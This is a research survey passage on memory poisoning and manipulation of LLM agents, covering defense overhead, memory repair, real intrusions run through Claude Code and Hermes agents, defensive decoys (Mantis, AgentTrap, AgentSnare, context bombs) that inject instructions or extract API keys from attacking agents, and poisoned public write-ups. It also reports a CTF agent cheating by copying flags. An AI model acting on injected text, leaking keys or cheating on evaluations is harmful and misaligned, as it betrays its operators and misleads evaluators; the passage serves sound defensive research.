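Most of what an agent reads is harmless, but a defense has to process all of it. *The Price of Safety* measured the drawbacks of this on five long conversations that contained no attacks. It tested a filter for suspicious phrases, a check that text came from the user, a model that screened each new turn, and a model that judged each recalled memory.

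None of the four defenses lowered accuracy detectably, though the study could have missed a drop of one or two percentage points. The two defenses that called a model used 1.5 and 3.0 percent more tokens, and all four together used 4.5 percent more. An earlier version of the study attributed a 4.4-point loss to the model that judged recalled memories, but most of that loss came from running the defended agent on a different model.

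The defense also withheld relevant memories, a problem that the accuracy figures did not show. The model that judged recalled memories withheld at least one on 14.9 percent of questions. A blind audit of 50 withheld memories found good reason to distrust only two. Another 26 were relevant to the question, although withholding them turned a correct answer into a wrong one in only three cases. The model judged each memory without the question or the conversation that the memory came from, so a version with more context might make fewer mistakes.

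The source check appears to have no downside only because the conversations had no source labels, so it treated everything as the user's words and had nothing to block. In Karunanidhi's last test, where the agent needed untrusted content, distrusting that content eliminated nearly all the correct answers.

ZoneClaw's overhead was mainly extra running time. In the blind-copy test on Qwen3.7-Plus, it used 7 percent more tokens than an undefended agent but took 2.26 times as long, because its processes mostly wait for one another. On 30 office tasks without an attack, it averaged 47.0 percent, compared with 50.6 percent for the undefended agent, a difference that could be due to chance.

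### Repairing a poisoned memory

In *MemSecBench*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent can clean up its own memory. They planted harmful rules in 310 cases on each of 24 combinations of harness, memory system and model. On average, the rule remained in memory in 84.2 percent of cases and led to the harmful outcome in 50.3 percent.

They then restored the same poisoned memory and asked the agent to compare it with the official files in its workspace and remove or correct only what was unsafe. The agent removed the planted rule in 86.3 percent of poisoned cases, but preserved all the harmless memories it was supposed to keep in only 62.5 percent. It did both in 56.1 percent, which means that in about three cases out of ten it removed the rule but also lost something useful.

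No memory system was reliably easy to repair. With GPT-5.5 and the memory system A-MEM, the agent completed both parts of the repair in 93.3 percent of poisoned cases on OpenClaw but only 24.0 percent on Hermes. Chen, Xie and colleagues judged the repairs by examining the final memory, including summaries and linked notes, and did not run the later task again. Their figures therefore show whether the rule was gone from the notes they could inspect, but not directly whether the agent's behavior returned to normal.

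Deleting only the original entry often leaves copies behind. In one test in *Forget the Lineage* (2026), a model wrote 967 memories from 2,795 turns of conversation. One memory may paraphrase a message, and a later summary may repeat a detail from an earlier one, but the store doesn't record these connections. Mem0 also writes the text of a deleted memory into its history table. A copy there is mainly a privacy problem unless something returns it to the agent's context window. A surviving summary is more dangerous because the agent can still recall it. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* warns that contamination can reappear this way after an apparent cleanup.

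In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, Ohrimenko (2026) found that current models failed to delete information on request even when they claimed to have forgotten it. Ohrimenko's system, DellM, keeps a graph of which messages depend on which others and uses it to decide what else to remove. It achieved a high deletion rate and kept the memory useful. But a user has to know what to delete first. The agents in MemSecBench had official files that contradicted the planted rules. Without such files, a user might not learn that an entry was false until the agent had acted on it.

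## Intrusions run by agents that keep memory between sessions

The tests described so far used assistants, shopping agents and office agents. Intruders' agents also keep memory, and since August 2025 several companies have published evidence of this from real operations. A defender could plant an entry in such a memory only if the agent writes part of it from what it reads on the target's network. The entry would affect later engagements only if the operator reused the memory against other targets. The investigators mostly wanted to know who the intruders were and how to stop them, so whether these two conditions were met has to be partly inferred.

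### GTG-2002 and GTG-1002

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal, whom Anthropic labels GTG-2002, who used Claude Code to steal data and then demanded money not to publish it. The campaign may have affected 17 or more organizations in a month, including healthcare providers and emergency services.

The operator put standing instructions in CLAUDE.md, a file that Claude Code loads in every session. The file contained preferred methods, rules for choosing among targets, and a cover story about authorized security testing. The operator apparently meant to use it against any victim, since the simulated version that Anthropic published includes a checklist for new networks. Nothing in the published account suggests that a victim's text got into the file. The file was only a guide, because Claude still decided how to get into each network and what to take.

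Text from a victim is more likely to end up in the agent's own summaries. Anthropic also published simulated examples of these summaries. One includes a plan to move on to the next victim after finishing the current one, and another lists several abandoned targets alongside the main one. They look like the summaries a harness makes when it compacts a long session. If the real ones were similar, the agent wrote them from a context window full of victims' data, and a single summary could cover several victims. But simulated examples can't show what the real summaries contained, and Anthropic does not say whether later sessions loaded them.

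GTG-1002, an espionage campaign probably linked to China, targeted about 30 organizations in September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* reports that the campaign's framework had Claude split each attack into small tasks for sub-agents, and lists "documentation and handoff" as the last phase. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of intruders' methods, records that the operators' servers provided "persistent operational state maintenance across campaign sessions".

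In this campaign, Claude Code automatically kept text files recording the services it discovered, the credentials it collected, the techniques it used and the progress of the attack. Much of the content of these files therefore came from victims' systems.

It is less clear that the agent ever reread the files. MITRE ATT&CK lists the saved state and the documentation separately, and describes the agent storing the documentation with stolen data waiting to be sent out. The word "handoff" also suggests that the files were partly for people. Documentation that only people read can't affect an agent in a later session. Neither source describes what the saved state contained or whether the operators kept one copy of it for all 30 targets.

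### GTG-10007's campaign memory

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives the fullest account of an offensive agent's memory, in its description of an espionage operation, GTG-10007. The operators were Chinese speakers, probably based in Changsha, and two were undergraduates. They targeted about 50 organizations, including government agencies in several regions. They ran separate lines of work in parallel, including intrusions, reconnaissance of foreign governments and research into security products. For reconnaissance and for work inside a compromised network, a lead agent divided the job among many sub-agents.

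The operation saved its target lists, harvested credentials, engagement state and standing instructions between sessions, so a new session could resume mid-campaign with everything the earlier ones had accumulated. Anthropic does not say who wrote each part, but its description of the work suggests the following.

| Saved item | Probable writer | What a target could influence |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | The operators | Nothing, unless the agents could edit them |
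| Target lists | The operators at first, then the reconnaissance agents | Server names, and what its servers report about their software |
| Harvested credentials | The agents | The usernames and passwords themselves |
| Engagement state | The agents | Whatever the agents noted about its systems |

The saved credentials are the strongest evidence that anything from a target entered the memory. Someone at the target organization chose those usernames and passwords, or set up the software that generated them, and the operation saved them for later sessions. A password is short, and an agent will try it rather than obey it or reason from it. But a saved password also implies that a certain account opens a certain system, which may be false. The engagement state could have held longer passages, such as a description of a document the agent had found, but Anthropic gives no example.

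The reconnaissance work shows memory affecting what the agents did next. It ran as a loop:

1. The workflow took a set of industries or other categories to scan.
2. It looked up matching systems in a search engine for internet-connected devices, then probed them to identify their software.
3. It mapped the exposed systems and compared them with known vulnerabilities.
4. It saved the findings to a project memory, and the findings widened the set of targets for the next sweep.

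An organization scanned in one of these sweeps had some influence over what the memory recorded about it, because probing tools identify software largely from a server's own replies. That influence may have been slight, since such tools usually reduce a reply to a product name and version number, which leaves no room for a sentence of planted text. Anthropic does not say whether the memory also kept the replies themselves.

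It also doesn't explain how findings widened the set of targets. The agents may have added other systems belonging to the same organization. Or they may have noticed a vulnerable product on one network and searched for it everywhere, in which case a false finding about that network could have sent them to another organization's. Either way, the agents used this memory across targets, since each sweep covered many organizations. It is unknown whether the agents carrying out intrusions read the same memory. Anthropic says only that the separate lines of work shared tools and infrastructure.

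In the group's research into security products, an agent examined the software inside network appliances, guessed where it was vulnerable, and checked those guesses against a knowledge base it had built up over time. This is the clearest statement in any of the cases that an agent maintained its own long-term notes. But the material came from manufacturers' software and from copies running in the operators' lab. A manufacturer might be able to get text into such a knowledge base, while the defender of an ordinary network would have no obvious way to do so.

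All of this ran on Claude models. In tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to store nearly all the planted memories about tools. Such refusals may protect GTG-10007 less, because a workflow that saves the findings of every sweep leaves the model less choice about what to store than an assistant has when deciding whether to take a note.

### Memory kept for one target at a time

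GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal group also described in Anthropic's 2026 report, organized its records differently. It kept a separate file for each target that set the scope of the work. Agents explored the target in parallel, and the workflow added their confirmed findings to a growing report before moving on to the next target. If only the operator's own methods carried over, a planted entry would have stopped affecting the agents when the engagement ended. Anthropic doesn't say whether the agents could still read the old reports.

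In a later campaign, the same group attacked about thirty AI companies in four days. It found one method that worked and reused it against the rest with small changes. The method may have been stored in an agent's memory, or the operator may have told the agents to use it again. The difference matters to a defender, because only an agent's own record of success could be influenced without first deceiving a person.

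GTG-20006, a Russian espionage group, used Claude Code skills to run much of its work, and the human operator stepped in mainly to refine those skills. An operator who regularly rewrites a skill could notice a strange step in it, but nobody would necessarily check a long list of findings as closely.

### What Hermes Agent saves by default

Investigators linked three intrusions in 2026 to Hermes Agent, which loads its notes automatically at the start of each session. According to *Hermes Agent Challenges OpenClaw*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the agent also writes a new skill when it judges that it has succeeded after working on a problem for a long time or fixing an error. A background system archives skills unused for more than 90 days and uses a language model to merge or archive others.

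An operator who left these settings unchanged would therefore have an agent that wrote its own notes and procedures, kept them for weeks and consulted them for every target. This is a reasonable expectation about any Hermes user, but it is weaker evidence than an intruder's memory file would be. None of the published accounts of these three cases describes anyone finding and reading such a file.

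### The Thai finance ministry

In July 2026 the security company Hunt.io, working with the researcher and journalist Bob Diachenko, found three folders that an intruder had left open on a server in Hong Kong. Hunt.io's *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended* (2026) reports that the folders contained 585 files, including the results of five tool calls by the Hermes AI agent. The operator had switched off the prompts for human approval of risky commands.

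The five files show that the agent read a good deal of text from the ministry's network. Four contained technical output from ministry machines, such as lists of services and files. The fifth came from a search of a web folder that belonged to the office of the ministry's most senior official and held performance evaluation forms and personnel records going back to 2012. Ministry staff had created and named those documents, so the agent was already reading text under the target's control. Hunt.io found no evidence that the operator had copied the documents out.

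The folders also contained a snapshot of the agent's settings, but Hunt.io reports no memory file or agent-written skill. Its statement that Hermes accumulates memory across sessions describes the software in general. Hunt.io did find that Hermes writes tool output to a folder with a predictable name, and a search of other open servers returned 575 results for that folder. The harness had thus saved the ministry's text in the five result files without the agent choosing to store it. Those files served as memory only if a later session opened them.

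All the system-specific scripts that Hunt.io describes concern the ministry. It is unknown whether the operator used the same Hermes installation against anyone else, or whether notes from the ministry intrusion would have carried over.

### Unit 42's operator in Zhuhai

Unit 42 studied an operator who goes by knaithe and KnYuan and is probably based in Zhuhai, China. The operator ran the Hermes agent with a DeepSeek model and sent it instructions through Telegram. Following one of those instructions, the agent started a file server in the operator's home directory, which exposed the whole workspace to the internet. Investigators found session logs, target lists, scripts and the settings of several AI tools.

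Unit 42 concluded that the setup was "designed to retain and reuse successful procedures across sessions". The evidence is mostly three skills. One came with Hermes, and the other two were custom procedures for searching an index of internet-connected devices and for attacking a certain kind of web service. Unit 42 says the operator added the custom skills. That is the natural reading, but Hermes also writes skills, and the published description does not include their text or history. The procedures were general enough to use against many targets, and the operator tried to exploit more than 460 in total, through manual and automated work combined.

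One recovered session, from May 7, 2026, shows what the agent might have learned from its targets. The agent looked for vulnerable installations of one product, found that the most likely target lacked a setting the attack needed, and judged the whole product a poor prospect. It then compared ten families of products, chose another and tried again. Replies from other people's servers had changed what it did for the rest of the session. Hermes's notes file is meant for lessons like "this product is rarely worth attacking", and that note would apply to every later target. Unit 42 does not report whether the agent saved such a note, and does not list either memory file among the material it recovered.

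The agent's attacks in that session failed, and all the break-ins that Unit 42 confirmed were the operator's manual work. The recovered material therefore contains no successful automated break-in for Hermes to turn into a skill. The choice of model may have made storage easier. DeepSeek V4-Pro stored most of the planted memories about tools in Pulipaka and colleagues' tests, though the operator may have used a different DeepSeek model.

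### The Taiwanese government systems

The largest of the three intrusions ran for four days at the start of July 2026. *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes an archive of 1,395 files that the Israeli company Dream recovered from the intrusion. Up to eight agents at a time carried out 12 waves of attacks. They compromised 85 government accounts and went on to a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies.

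Dream did not name the country. *China-Linked Hackers Use AI Agents in Autonomous Attack on Taiwan* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the Financial Times identified it as Taiwan, citing a person familiar with the matter, and that the toolkit combined Hermes with OpenClaw. Taiwan's digital ministry then confirmed that AI-assisted attacks from overseas had targeted government agencies in July and said the agencies had "handled" the incident, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (2026).

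The sources disagree about how much the agents did alone, which affects any guess about who wrote the files. Dream described a fully autonomous operation. The ministry described a "hybrid approach" that combined conventional hacking with AI agents, according to *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026). Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* (2026) calls the operation "near-autonomous" because people chose the targets and built the framework. That seems the fairest description, and it allows that people wrote some of the standing material in the archive while agents wrote the rest.

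There is good evidence that the target's own documents reached the agents and influenced their work. Tenable reports that the agents found a link in the code of a government portal and followed it to a documentation site for the national login system. They copied the documentation, downloaded two sample projects and reviewed the code for flaws. The agents had decided by themselves to spend effort on this material, which the defenders' side had published, but the review did not lead to a confirmed break-in.

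The archive also contained stolen government data in Traditional Chinese, the script used in Taiwan, alongside internal messages in Simplified Chinese. Stolen data counts as memory only if an agent later reads it back, and the published accounts don't mention Hermes's notes files or any skills the agents wrote.

Paganini reports that the framework kept ranking possible routes of attack and reordered them as new evidence came in. The operation began at one government portal and spread to other organizations, so what the agents learned on the first network probably influenced what they did on later ones. It is uncertain whether the ranking was saved between sessions or only stayed in use while the framework ran. Lagonsin describes the "Learning Cycles" that Dream identified as searches of vulnerability databases, software repositories and published research. These are public sources, so the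 name is not evidence that the agents kept lessons from earlier engagements.

### How intruders check what their agents find

A false entry has to pass any checks made before the agent or harness saves it, and several of these operations did check. GTG-50020's workflow retested whether each finding gave working access before adding it to the report. GTG-10007 told its research agents to require evidence. Lagonsin reports that in the Taiwan case, separate agents rechecked each finding before the framework treated it as confirmed.

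These checks mostly test whether something works. They would catch a made-up password, but not one that opened a decoy account. A false note about where a company keeps its backups might never be tested during the engagement, because nothing the agent was doing depended on it. None of the published accounts mentions checking whether a saved note came from the operator or from a target, information that the source labels in ZoneClaw and Aegis are meant to preserve.

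Human review was uneven. Anthropic found that people still chose the targets and reviewed the results in the operations it studied in 2026, so someone might well have noticed a memory entry that pointed an agent at a strange new target. But GTG-10007's reconnaissance ran continuously and expanded its own list of targets, and the operator in the Thai case had turned off the approval prompts. The operator in Unit 42's case did not stop the agent from publishing the operator's own home directory.

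## Mantis and AgentTrap: decoys that redirect an attacking agent during an intrusion

A defender can influence an intruder's agent without access to its memory, because whatever the target returns becomes input to the attacking model. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) treats this as a way for a defender to send text to the agent. Researchers have since built decoys that stall an attacking agent, take its credentials or make it quit.

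Anyone who runs a server can use the same channel. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, showed that a malicious web server's responses could hijack a security tool examining it, potentially giving the server's owner access to the tester's system.

### Mantis

Pasquini and colleagues built Mantis, an open-source system that runs fake services alongside a machine's real ones. One decoy is a file server that lets anyone log in. Another is a web login page with a deliberate SQL injection flaw, so a visitor can get past the login by typing database commands into the form. Both weaknesses are common in hacking exercises. Models have probably seen many examples in training, so they tend to try these services early.

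Mantis waits until an agent exploits a decoy, which the researchers call the activation event. Ordinary users have little reason to break into a login page, so doing so is good evidence of hostile intent. Activation is weaker evidence on the file server, where a curious employee could log in the same way. Waiting also helps the defender because, as Pasquini and colleagues observed, an agent is easier to steer once its attack seems to be working. Mantis then adds an instruction to the decoy's response and presents it as the next step of the attack. A person using a normal terminal or browser cannot see this text.

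The instruction can either stall the agent or counterattack. To stall the agent, Mantis sends it into a fake file system where every folder contains more folders. None of the agents tested tried to turn back. The defender can also put thousands of folders at each level, which raises the attacker's costs because the model has to read every listing. To counterattack, Mantis gets the agent to run a command that gives the defender control of the agent's machine. This gains the defender little if the operator has isolated that machine, and it raises legal problems.

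Pasquini and colleagues tested Mantis against three agents, running mainly on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agents attacked three practice machines rated "very easy", with ten runs for each combination. Without Mantis, they broke into the real service in six to ten of every ten runs. With it, they succeeded in under 3 percent of runs. The defender won about 95 percent of runs, meaning that the real attack failed and the stalling or counterattack worked. When Mantis failed, it was usually because the agent had bungled its attack on the fake login page and moved to another service before it received the instruction.

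The easy machines made the test harder for Mantis, since an agent that can quickly break into the real service has less time to fall for a decoy. They were also the only practical choice, because the best agent failed all ten attempts on two harder machines even without a defense. The models are a bigger limitation, because both are now more than two years old and, in later tests, newer models were much harder to distract with fixed traps.

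### Traps that need no hidden instruction

Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky (2025), in *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, describe 15 techniques for misleading an attacking agent, only one of which requires prompt injection. Eleven rely at least partly on plausible false information. A wrong version number, for example, can lead the agent to try to exploit a well-known flaw that the server doesn't have. In 20 trials on a file server with 250 folders nested inside one another, the agent PentestGPT consistently followed them to the bottom. They report protecting all 11 practice machines they tested, and they released CHeaT, a tool that plants the traps automatically.

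Some of the agents that Ayzenshteyn and colleagues studied keep a running summary of what they have learned. One model condenses each tool's output, and another adds the findings to the summary and uses it to plan. The researchers counted a false statement as successful once it entered this summary, because the agent took it into account in later steps. In effect, they measured the writing stage of memory injection within a single attack.

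### How AgentTrap obtains an agent's API key

A honeypot usually gives every visitor the same prepared responses. Wang, Yu and Sun (2026), in *AgentTrap*, built one that adapts to the attack:

1. The defender adds web addresses that ordinary users never visit but that an agent scanning the site is likely to find.
2. When an agent sends a request to one of these addresses, a language model writes the response. It uses the agent's earlier requests and the real application's current state to keep its answers consistent.
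3. If the agent keeps probing with more targeted requests, the responses make the address look easier to exploit.
4. Finally, a response claims that privileged access requires an API key, a secret string that lets a program use an online service.

An agent often has access to an API key because its harness needs one to call the language model. If the agent accepts the planted claim about what the server requires, it may look up its own key and send it to the decoy in pursuit of its goal.

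The test application had a real page with an SQL injection flaw and a separate decoy page. Wang, Yu and Sun tested AgentTrap alongside a fixed decoy and a simpler adaptive decoy that always asked for the key after three interactions. Eight publicly available agents attacked the application, each with two models and three runs per model, for a total of 48 runs per defense.

| Defense | Runs that reached the real target | Runs that gave up an API key |
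|---|---|---|
| None | 46 of 48 (95.8%) | not applicable |
| Fixed decoy | 44 of 48 (91.7%) | 0 of 48 |
| Key request after three interactions | 43 of 48 (89.6%) | 5 of 48 (10.4%) |
| AgentTrap | 38 of 48 (79.2%) | 9 of 48 (18.8%) |

The averages hide large differences between agents. The next table combines each agent's two models, so every figure is out of six runs.

| Agent | Models | Reached target, no defense | Reached target, AgentTrap | Gave up key, AgentTrap |
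|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDA | Claude | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Claude Code | Claude | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| PentestGPT | Claude | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| pentest-ai | DeepSeek | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| PentAGI | DeepSeek | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Strix | DeepSeek | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| CAI | DeepSeek | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| PentestAgent | DeepSeek | 5 | 3 | 4 |

All nine keys came from CAI and PentestAgent, which also account for six of the eight attacks that AgentTrap prevented. The other six agents reached the real target in 35 of 36 runs without a defense and 33 of 36 with AgentTrap, a difference that could easily be chance.

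CAI and PentestAgent could read the key from the environment where they ran their commands, and their models accepted it as a plausible value to try in the attack. CAI's instructions tell the model to check responses for malicious content, but that didn't help when the request looked like part of an exploit. (CAI comes from Alias Robotics, where Mayoral-Vilches works.) The two agents did worse with the smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash, giving up the key in all six runs and never reaching the real target. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, they gave it up in three of six runs and reached the target in five, so at least two runs lost the key and still succeeded.

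AIDA, Claude Code and PentestGPT ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5. Wang, Yu and Sun found in the run records that the models recognized an attempt to harvest credentials and refused to disclose the key. They credit the models' reasoning, since these three agents had no special protection. The records support that explanation, but no agent ran on both Claude and DeepSeek, so the test can't fully separate the effect of the model from that of the harness. Although the models recognized the trap, the Claude-based agents still reached the real target in 16 of 18 runs.

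Strix was protected instead by running its attack tools in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no access to the process holding the API key. Even if the model had believed the decoy, it could not have found the key. An operator can therefore defeat this counterattack with ordinary software design, whichever model the agent uses. Wang, Yu and Sun assume an attacker who hasn't done so. They don't explain why pentest-ai and PentAGI didn't leak their keys.

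### AgentSnare and decoys that grow

In *AgentSnare*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 13 fixed traps of the kinds used in Mantis and *Cloak, Honey, Trap* against six newer models. On average, the traps affected the agent's behavior in fewer than four of 20 steps. Agents ignored six traps because the traps were unrelated to what they were trying at the time, and gave up on another five after one or two checks. They got past the remaining two and continued with an attack they had already confirmed would work on the real target.

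AgentSnare tries to avoid these failures by building the decoy as the agent explores it. The protected website advertises a fake maintenance login, which leads to a simulated computer. When the agent opens a file that doesn't exist yet, a small language model invents contents to suit what the agent has done so far. Separate software records each invented detail, so a password or file name stays the same if the agent checks it again. To train the small model, the researchers simulated attacks and selected the invented contents that kept the attacker exploring.

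The researchers tested AgentSnare on 15 web applications with known vulnerabilities, using PentestGPT with four models: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, MiniMax M3 and GLM-5.3. Each model had three attempts at each application, and they counted an application as exploited if any attempt succeeded. For comparison, they also tested Cowrie, a widely used honeypot with scripted responses, and HoneyLLMd, which uses a language model to write its responses.

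| Defense | Tool calls spent on the decoy | Claims of success based on decoy evidence | Real targets exploited (of 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | not applicable | not applicable | 29 |
| Fixed traps | not measured | not measured | 29 |
| Cowrie | 15.6% | 28.9% | 19 |
| HoneyLLMd | 28.4% | 71.4% | 13 |
| AgentSnare | 49.9% | 89.5% | 0 |

After agents first entered AgentSnare's decoy, they directed 57.2 percent of their remaining actions to it. Keeping the invented details consistent seems to matter. In a separate test with a smaller MiniMax model, four of the 15 applications remained exploitable when a larger language model made up each response without software to track the details. Adding that software reduced the number to one, and the full AgentSnare system reduced it to zero.

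AgentSnare's result looks far better than AgentTrap's, but the tests differed. AgentTrap had to protect a flaw that agents exploited in nearly every undefended run. AgentSnare's targets were harder, and two of the four attacking models could exploit only two or three of the 15 applications even when no defense was in place. The agents attacking AgentSnare were also limited to 200 tool calls per run. The decoy used up about half of these, so an operator willing to pay for longer attacks might still get through.

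### Context bombing

A defender can also try to make the attacking model refuse to continue. A context bomb, described in Tracebit's *Context Bombs* (2026), is a short text designed to trigger the model's safeguards. Tracebit, which sells decoys, hid these texts in a canary, a decoy resource that alerts the defender when somebody reads it. When an agent reads the text, the model or the company hosting it may stop the run. Text about dangerous biology worked best on the leading Western models, while text about politically sensitive subjects worked on Chinese models hosted by Chinese companies. Tracebit largely avoided text about hacking, because an agent that has got far enough to find it is clearly willing to hack.

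Tracebit compared runs with and without a context bomb in a cloud account of about 300 resources. Across five models and 152 runs, the share of runs in which the agent gained full administrator access fell from 57 to 5 percent. For Claude Opus 4.8, it fell from 93 percent to zero. *Cloak, Honey, Trap* had already included triggering a model's safeguards among its techniques, though Tracebit believed it was the first to use context bombs defensively.

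Schneier (2026), in *Prompt Injections for Defense*, points out that the method works only against agents with safeguards, and expects more attackers to run models without them on their own computers. Tracebit had not tested models with their safeguards removed. Part of the effect on Chinese models may come from the hosting company's filters, which an operator could avoid by running the same model privately.

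Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026) extends the name "context bomb" to nine kinds of trap, most of which mislead the agent or waste its time. With all nine in place, seven models completed an average of 0.23 objectives per run, down from 2.48. Four of the models, which had reached at least one objective in 39 of 40 runs without the traps, reached none with them. OpenAI's Astra still succeeded in eight of ten runs, though its average run grew from 9 to 81 minutes. Tracebit says more capable models were harder to deceive. It excluded refusals, so these results don't measure the original context bomb method.

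One of Tracebit's nine traps, a fake security report that described real targets as canaries, worked almost as well alone. Among the same four models, the number of runs that reached an objective fell from 39 to 2 out of 40, and some agents accepted the report and stopped early. The agents trusted a document from an unknown source to describe the network, much as an assistant might trust a false note about a software mirror.

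### Agents that expect decoys

The agents in most of these tests had no instructions for recognizing decoys. *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) presents an attacking agent with such instructions and compares two versions of it, using the same models, tools and targets. One version received only the raw results of its probes, while the other also received labels for known signs of a honeypot and a rule for interpreting them.

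The version of the agent without clues correctly identified 189 of 1,008 honeypots (19 percent), while the version with clues identified 979 (97 percent). The version with clues also mistook a real login service for a honeypot less often, in 1 of 142 cases compared with 7. The telltale signs appeared about equally often in both versions' results, so the agent without clues usually had the evidence but didn't interpret it correctly.

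The 97 percent figure comes from conditions that favored the attacker. The three honeypots, Cowrie, Conpot and GasPot, are open-source programs that researchers have studied for years, and the clues described their known weaknesses. Much of the agent's success therefore came from a rule people had written for it. A custom decoy would have no such published signs. Cordeiro and colleagues also used three mid-sized open models, so stronger models might have recognized more honeypots without help.

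An agent may attack a trap even after recognizing it. Prinos, Brush and Denton (2026), in *Hacking the Hackers*, gave 21 models a questionnaire that asked what they would attack in a set of files and web traffic. The models chose the bait 78.5 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for 47 human security testers in an earlier study. When models identified a trap in their reasoning, they still chose to attack it about 73 percent of the time. However, the questionnaire had no penalty for choosing bait, and a real agent might be more careful if its operator had told it to stay hidden. All three researchers work at Horizon3.ai, a security company.

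The questionnaire results also suggest that decoys are better at revealing an AI attacker than at diverting it. The decoys made the human testers 22 percent less likely to choose a real weakness but had no detectable effect on the models, which tended to choose both the bait and the real target. AgentTrap's fixed decoy had a similarly small effect. AgentSnare did divert agents, but it responded to them over many steps, which a questionnaire can't reproduce.

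Wang, Zhao and colleagues also tested AgentSnare against Rouxii running on GPT-5.4. Rouxii exploited none of the 15 applications and spent 39.6 percent of its tool calls on the decoy, slightly more than PentestGPT had with the same model. However, a smaller share of its success claims relied on decoy evidence, 77.6 percent compared with 96.5 percent for PentestGPT. GPT-5.4 had exploited only three applications without a defense, so this was a fairly weak test of whether an agent that expects decoys can get past one.

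Warning an agent about decoys can also hinder its attack. *Context bombs* (Cox, 2026) describes earlier Tracebit research in which agents warned of possible deception were significantly less likely to cause the worst outcomes. Tracebit also reports that, after OpenAI's own agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI recommended decoys at the Black Hat security conference, partly because an agent that doubts whether a credential is safe to use will work more slowly.

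None of these studies tested whether a decoy affected a later engagement. AgentSnare comes closest to producing something an agent might carry forward, because the agents in its tests made 648 claims of success based on evidence from the decoy. An agent that saves its successes, as Hermes does, could store such a claim as a record or a skill. The Claude models in AgentTrap's tests might instead have saved a warning about the decoy.

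## Poisoned Playbooks: false public knowledge read by security agents

A decoy can mislead only an agent that finds it. Hacking agents also consult public sources, as those in the Taiwan operation did. False information in those sources could reach an intruder's agent that never connects to the defender's network. *Poisoned Playbooks* (Park, Choi and Nam, 2026) tested what security agents do with such information.

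### What security agents look up

Much of the evidence comes from capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, exercises in which the solver breaks into a practice system or cracks a code to find a hidden string, the flag. People who solve a challenge often publish a write-up explaining how. In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) added web search to an existing agent, and its success rate on a set of old challenges rose from 12.59 to 24.07 percent. The logs contained 71 instances of cheating, 63 in which the agent copied a flag from an outside source and eight in which it used a write-up. The agent evidently trusted what it found, but much of the improvement came from finding answers rather than from better hacking. Some evaluators now expect agents to look up answers. In *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues (2026) let agents search the web but removed known write-ups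 from the results.

Real targets have no published flag, but agents attacking them still need technical details the model didn't learn in training. *KryptoPilot* (Liu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5.1 on nine hard cryptography challenges, each based on a published research paper. The model's reasoning was correct on two challenges without help, four with the paper's abstract, and all nine with the full paper. On one challenge, it reasoned correctly without help but went wrong after reading the abstract, although nobody had tampered with the text.

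Agents that attack known flaws in real software need similar help. *FORGE* (2026) describes a system that first reads vulnerability databases, GitHub security advisories, software patches and collections of known exploits (code or methods that take advantage of a flaw). For a newly announced flaw, most of the available information may come from unofficial write-ups.

### Placing a false write-up in advance

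Park and colleagues studied an attack in which somebody publishes a false write-up where security agents are likely to look, such as GitHub or a blog. The attacker has no access to the agent, its private memory or the system it is working on, and no contact with its operator. Each write-up took 30 to 60 minutes to produce, and one could mislead every agent that retrieved it.

Each write-up looks like an ordinary account of how somebody solved a problem and gives the agent no orders, but it contains a false claim, usually about something the agent can't see in the code it has, such as the behavior of a library or a browser. Some of these claims led agents to dismiss a real vulnerability as unexploitable. Others led them to pursue an attack route that didn't exist, or to identify the right kind of flaw but use a method that wouldn't work.

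### How often agents accepted the false claims

Park and colleagues built an agent that searched 8,651 security write-ups by keyword and similarity. They ran it mainly on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and repeated some tests on GPT-5.3 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The tasks included 11 CTF challenges, many from the site Dreamhack. People discuss Dreamhack's challenges mostly in Korean, so there was little English material to contradict a false write-up.

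In the simplest tests, the researchers gave the agent the false write-up along with the challenge files. In the end-to-end tests, they added it to a private copy of the agent's store. The agent then had to retrieve it and attempt the challenge with its usual tools. Where necessary, they also withheld the correct write-ups, creating what they call an information monopoly. They counted a false claim as adopted if the agent's strategy depended on something found only in the false write-up.

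When given the false write-up, Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 both rejected the claims in some of the 11 challenges and both adopted them in others. In the remaining challenges, only Opus 4 adopted them. In the comparison between companies, Claude adopted the claim in all five challenges tested, and GPT-5.3 and Gemini did so in all nine of theirs. The 100% adoption rates are probably due in part to the comparison's design, which used only selected challenges and provided no write-up other than the false one.

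The researchers then tested Opus 4.6 on 11 known vulnerabilities in real software.

| Vulnerabilities | Software | False claims adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Well documented | Jenkins, Log4j, Spring | 0 of 3 |
| Published after the model's training data ended | React, SharePoint, n8n, Oracle EBS, WSUS, OpenSSL, Tika | 7 of 7 |
| Also recent, but the model knew the relevant part of the software | Redis | 0 of 1 |

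The three well-documented flaws are as severe as the others, so severity doesn't explain the difference. An earlier model adopted the false claim about Redis, but Opus 4.6 rejected it, citing specific knowledge of how Redis isolates scripts.

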